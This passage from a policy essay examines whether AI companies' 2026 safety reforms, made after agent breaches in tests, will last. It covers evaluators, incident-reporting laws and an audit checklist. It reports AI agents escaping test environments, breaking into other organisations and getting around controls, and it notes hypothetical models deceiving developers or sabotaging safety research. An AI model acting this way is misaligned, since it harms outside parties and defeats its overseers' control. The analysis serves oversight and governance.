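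Unlike most of the changes here, putting safety into performance reviews affects what managers gain by cutting corners. But these were guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also covered only one stage of training, not how staff and customers use the finished model.

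Six weeks later, Control Room required an approved safety justification for every job in which a model acts as an agent. If that means the same kind of document, a suggestion quickly became a condition of running the job. Approval could also become a formality, as in the hypothetical refinery where supervisors sign a stack of permits at the start of each shift. The number of runs that someone has vetoed would help show whether it has.

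OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence about culture, because safety conflicted with a planned release. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped the release, which was due in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

It is less clear how much OpenAI lost by giving up the release, because a release is easier to give up when the next model is nearly ready. OpenAI published safety documentation for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and by 18 November it was already rating a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as EconoTimes reported.

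### Evaluators, the White House accord and California's lawsuit

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Depending on the work, the evaluators may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible.

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
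- METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

OpenAI says the agreements "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro quotes this sentence but goes further, saying OpenAI admits that political pressure forced it to act. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the voluntary accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes.

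The idea predates the accord. OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators for years, and METR was already reviewing the breach in July. In mid-September, two weeks before the accord, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let evaluators work inside the company, as the news agency ANI reported. The accord may have made that promise harder to drop.

The agreements could let outsiders test some of OpenAI's claims. If METR finds that the monitoring covers the largest run and catches what it should, that will be stronger evidence than OpenAI's own posts. The lack of independent checks was a weakness of Responsible Care in its early years. But OpenAI chose these evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and nobody has said what happens if one of them reports that a run should stop.

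In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped from testing environments, and asks the court to order safeguards. ITPro reports that he blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI describes the opposite priorities in an account of its safeguards published the day the suit made the news. The company says stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and points to the pauses and to GPT-6.1 Astra.

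These are allegations, and an attorney general has an incentive to choose the largest number he can defend. The 80 alleged escapes could all be near disasters, or they could be a few serious breaches and many cases in which a model briefly reached a website. The dates matter most, because if nearly all the escapes came before August, the suit mostly describes the company as it was when it failed in July. If they continued at the same rate through the autumn, that would suggest the reforms have done little for containment. However, better monitoring also finds more escapes, just as pilots filed many more reports once they trusted the reporting system.

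The case could also produce better evidence than any voluntary review, since a court can make a company hand over emails and meeting minutes from before the breach. These might show who asked for monitoring on the July tests and who refused it. But staff at other companies may learn from the case to write less down.

### Too early to judge durability

By the start of December 2026, less than five months had passed since OpenAI traced the breach, which is far too short to show that the changes will last. In the coal mines Madsen studied, the benefit took about five years to disappear. In Liu and Triantis's model, if the extra attention after an error takes 12 months to fade on average, about 70% of it would remain in early December. A company that will eventually forget everything it learned should therefore still look almost the same as one that won't forget any of it. The September escape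 also renewed everyone's attention just when it might have begun to fade.

OpenAI is already talking about competitive pressure that could weaken its reforms. On 30 November it proposed that the industry set common limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, and cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In September it had also called for mandatory national rules, under the heading of an open "policy window", a term Kingdon made famous.

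Since July, OpenAI has come closest to double-loop learning by questioning how capable its products should become. So far this is a proposal, and it leaves open who would enforce the limits. The complaint about cost is more informative, because NASA's safety reforms also began to weaken when people decided they were too expensive, and OpenAI has to worry about rivals as well as its budget.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

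In February 2026, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor and Transformer reported that it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Anthropic seems to have learned from OpenAI's accident, starting with the discovery that it had already had several of its own.

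In mid-August Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, in a post of 31 August, Anthropic described a partial pause of its own, announcing that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its practice was now more cautious than its written policy required. That is better than falling short of the policy, but a company can drop a voluntary pause more quietly than a published pledge.

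Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic says it decided this independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

If the delay was already planned, the incidents did not cause it. Anthropic has the same motive as OpenAI for saying so, because calling a delay planned makes it look prudent rather than like a sign of trouble. A dated proposal from before July would support the claim. Without one, it is hard to believe that three breaches had no influence on decisions about how fast to build the next model, even if nobody mentioned them.

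Meta's response is harder to assess. Infosecurity Magazine reported on 6 August 2026 that Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing an incident. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so it helped his argument as well as Meta's customers. The delay may have been a response to the incident reported in August, or to something Meta found in ordinary testing.

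Google also signed the White House accord. Axios wrote in August that every major AI lab, which would include Google, had reported recent cyber incidents, and that all the leading companies had signed a letter in favour of "pacing" development. On 30 September, the day after the accord, Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model, with access restricted at first. OpenAI and Anthropic also release some models to selected partners first, so Google may have planned this long before July.

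## Which conditions for lasting reform AI developers meet

AI developers made most of their 2026 safety changes voluntarily, so they can undo them. In older industries, five conditions seem to have helped reforms last: an investigator independent of the company, reporting of near misses as well as harm, peers who suffer from one another's accidents, rules that outlast a change of leaders, and a technology stable enough that old lessons still apply. This list comes from a small number of famous cases, and some reforms have lasted without all five. The US Navy's submarine programme, for example, had no rivals to police it. As of early December 2026, AI development fully meets none of the five conditions, though it partly meets most.

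### An investigator the company didn't choose

The NTSB can investigate an airliner crash in the United States without the airline's consent. AI has no equivalent investigator. Companies largely investigate and report their own breaches, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, and critics think this gives them too much control. OpenAI, for instance, chose which outside groups would examine the Hugging Face breach and which dates they would look at. California's lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand over more, but lawyers trying to win a case mainly look for fault.

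Two bills in Congress would each create an investigative board. Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September 2026, would have the president appoint five members and the Senate confirm them. The board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the other bill on 18 November. It would put its board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

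Neither board could order a company to change anything, but that may not matter much, since the NTSB can't either. Both bills' focus on cyber incidents is a more serious limit. If a model sabotaged its developer's safety research without breaking into anything, it isn't clear that either board could investigate. A board's independence also depends on who fills its seats. Most of the Chemical Safety Board's seats have stood empty, and a president who disliked an AI board could leave its seats empty too.

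Bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress convenes. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That should help Markey if he reintroduces his bill, although President Trump could still veto it.

### Reporting near misses

The Hugging Face breach caused no known physical harm, so it is a good test of whether a reporting rule covers incidents less serious than a disaster.

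California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers of the most advanced models must report:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage.
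- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

The first three require actual harm, so the breach could count only under the fourth. It might count because OpenAI's agents got around its controls and the test was meant to elicit hacking rather than deception. But a lawyer could argue that exploiting a security flaw isn't deceiving anyone, or that breaking into one company doesn't show a risk to 50 lives.

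New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definition, but it gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). The New York State Senate's earlier text, which passed first, was broader. It covered several kinds of event, including some autonomous behaviour by a model, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The breach would have been more likely to count under that wording.

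*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definitions of a serious incident in the EU AI Act and from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, leave out near misses. The Act's detailed reporting deadlines apply to "high-risk" systems, and the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. A separate, voluntary code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. It includes a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so it may come closest to covering what happened in July.

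Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would apparently not have applied to the OpenAI breach, which began inside a structured test of an unreleased model.

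In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), of Apollo Research, proposed a definition that would catch many more near misses. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a "national security case", which is a safety case limited to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident. For example, if the company had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur find security flaws, and a teenager used it to find one, the company would have to report this even if the teenager did no damage. A government agency could then investigate and require every relevant developer to make changes, which is more power than the NTSB has. However, because the company writes the claims, it could make them so vague that few events would count as incidents.

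| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline to report | Would it have covered the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Arguable |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Arguable, under the same definition |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably not |
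| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | Possibly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | 15 days | Apparently not |
| Ortega's proposal | Not adopted | 24 hours | Not as written, because it covers only released models |

Several of these rules are designed for accidents that happen after a company has released a model, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests. SB 53 does more to cover companies' internal use of their models. Its incident reports must state whether the incident involved such use, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks they have found in it.

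Public databases can't fill the gap. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but it relies on volunteers and news reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that the database held 657 incidents in May 2024 and that four named people had submitted about half of them. A near miss inside a laboratory will reach such a database only if someone discloses it. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer without that job who notices something odd has to rely on older, more general laws.

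Confidential reporting worked for pilots, and the California and New York laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California will publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. But anonymity is difficult when only a handful of companies build such models. The states may have to remove so much detail that engineers at rival companies learn little more than how many incidents occurred.

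### Rivals with a shared reputation

American utilities created INPO after Three Mile Island because they feared that another meltdown anywhere could put them all out of business. AI developers have some reason for the same fear. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The bill is unlikely to pass, but it would stop careful and careless companies alike.

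There are also few enough leading developers for their chief executives to meet as a group, and six of the companies signed the White House accord. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody grades the signatories in front of one another, as INPO does with nuclear operators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets its members share information about risks but doesn't inspect them.

The comparison with INPO is weakest on competition. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. If a breach makes people distrust AI in general, every developer suffers, but if it makes them distrust one company, its competitors gain. Anthropic's claim in August that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary looks like an attempt to gain from distrust of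 OpenAI.

Developers may find it easier to support a law that binds everyone than to police one another. OpenAI and Anthropic both helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Their involvement evidently didn't keep out every demanding rule, since Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state had done.

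### Rules that outlast their authors

A state law is harder to abandon than a company policy. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a new chief executive can still drop a published safeguard if the company discloses the change. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic could abandon its pledge to pause, provided that it explained why.

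The penalties are also small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large, so each fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

New York amended its law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March narrowed the definition of an incident and gave a state office the power to write and enforce detailed rules. Developers will pay the office's running costs, which may protect it from the kind of budget threat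 that the Chemical Safety Board has faced.

The federal government poses the bigger threat to state laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits, but as introduced it would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" in those areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an outline of 19 November would let stronger state laws survive, though nobody has published the full text. Repealing a law passed by Congress would take another act of Congress, which is harder than withdrawing an agency rule like the one that followed the explosion in West, Texas.

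Unusually, much of this legislation came before the accident. SB 53 followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended incident reporting and outside evaluation. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft of 4 June 2026, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The breach may have made the Act more urgent but can't have inspired it.

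### Lessons for the next model

AI models change within months, whereas inspectors can still check a submarine's pipe joints for the faults they feared in 1963, because the sea hasn't changed. About four months after the breach, OpenAI was already rating GPT-6.2 Astra. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia said on 1 December, arguing against a proposal to block some state AI rules for that long (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

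Some lessons, such as how one model cheats on a particular test, will quickly become outdated, but lessons about people and organisations should last longer. The warnings about the agents' message board stalled inside OpenAI much as Bert Dunn's memo stalled before Three Mile Island, even though the two industries use completely different machines.

Rapid change can also help. Reactors run for decades, so some old designs remain in use long after engineers know how to build safer ones. An AI developer can build a new safeguard into every later model, but engineers in a hurry can leave it out by accident, so somebody has to check each model. Legal definitions need checking too, because SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and more efficient training could produce a dangerous model with fewer. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to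 such definitions every year.

### Whether aviation and nuclear power are good models

Ortega argues for borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens because an accident in any of these fields, or in AI, could kill thousands of people within months. This is a good reason to want an incident system for AI, but not to expect the systems those fields use to work for it. Airlines fly many similar planes, and most crashes leave wreckage from which investigators can find a cause. AI has had almost no fatal accidents with a clear cause, and the evidence investigators would need is on the company's own servers.

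People may also give reporting systems too much credit. Agarwal and Nene attribute a drastic fall in aviation accidents to collecting and analysing incidents. But engines, navigation and training improved over the same decades, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects from those of reporting.

We also learn little from counting AI incidents unless we know how much people use AI. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that a rise in reports could mean more danger, more use or more attention from journalists. Suppose a company has five escapes in a million agent runs one year and ten in ten million the next. Escapes have doubled, but the risk per run has fallen by 80%.

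The best reply to the sceptics is that regulators created much of aviation's good evidence. Airliners carry flight recorders because governments required them. California already requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their collisions and the miles they drive. This is Abraham and colleagues' main example, and it shows that the approach can work for AI too. Unlike air crash investigators, AI investigators with the right records could also recreate much the same situation many times and see how often the model does the same thing.

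The sceptics have a good case against copying the NTSB or INPO in detail. Their case against requiring companies to keep records and let outsiders see them is much weaker, because recording each accident properly matters more when there are fewer to learn from.

### A checklist for one year later

Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test in March 2027 and copy files from another company. In March 2028, a board member or regulator asks whether the developer has really made the reforms it promised. The right-hand column shows how the developer might answer.

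| Question | Evidence to ask for | The imaginary company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigated, and what could they see? | The investigators' contract, the dates they covered, and any requests the company refused | An outside firm saw six weeks of records, but the first warning came nine weeks before the escape |
| Which reforms had someone proposed earlier, and who had refused them? | Dated budget requests, minutes and messages from before the escape | Engineers had asked for wider monitoring twice, and the head of research had refused |
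| Does every cause have a remedy? | A list that matches each cause to a change | Nine of the ten causes have one; the exception is pressure to finish tests before a launch |
| Do people work differently? | Monitoring records, and an unannounced drill | Monitors cover 97% of runs, and staff stopped a planted test agent in 20 minutes |
| Has safety ever won against a deadline? | Runs and releases that someone delayed or vetoed, and every exception | Managers approved 400 safety cases and rejected none |
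| Are near misses becoming rarer for the amount of use? | Escapes per million agent runs, counted in the same way in both years | Six escapes in 2 million runs before, 15 in 10 million after |
| Did the reforms survive a new model and a new manager? | The same checks, repeated on the latest model and after the reformer has left | The latest model passed, but the head of safety has been there throughout |
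| Who would find out if the company dropped them? | Published commitments, legal duties and auditors' rights | The monitoring is in its published framework; the veto is only in an internal memo |

"Has there been another serious escape?" is missing on purpose, because serious escapes are probably rare enough that one clean year would prove little.

The 400 approvals are the most worrying answer. They could mean that teams fix problems before they apply, so the board member should ask to see drafts that reviewers sent back. If there are none, the reviews are probably a formality. The near-miss figures are encouraging, because the rate fell from 3 to 1.5 per million runs even though better monitoring should have found more escapes. But the comparison holds only if the runs are similar, since a company could improve its rate just by adding millions of easy ones.

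Judging by these answers, the company has probably become better at noticing an escape, but it hasn't shown that anyone would stop an important run just before a launch. The board could write the veto power into the published framework, so that SB 53 would require the company to explain publicly if it removed that power. The board should also ask which runs make up the 3% that nobody monitors, because the largest run might be among them.
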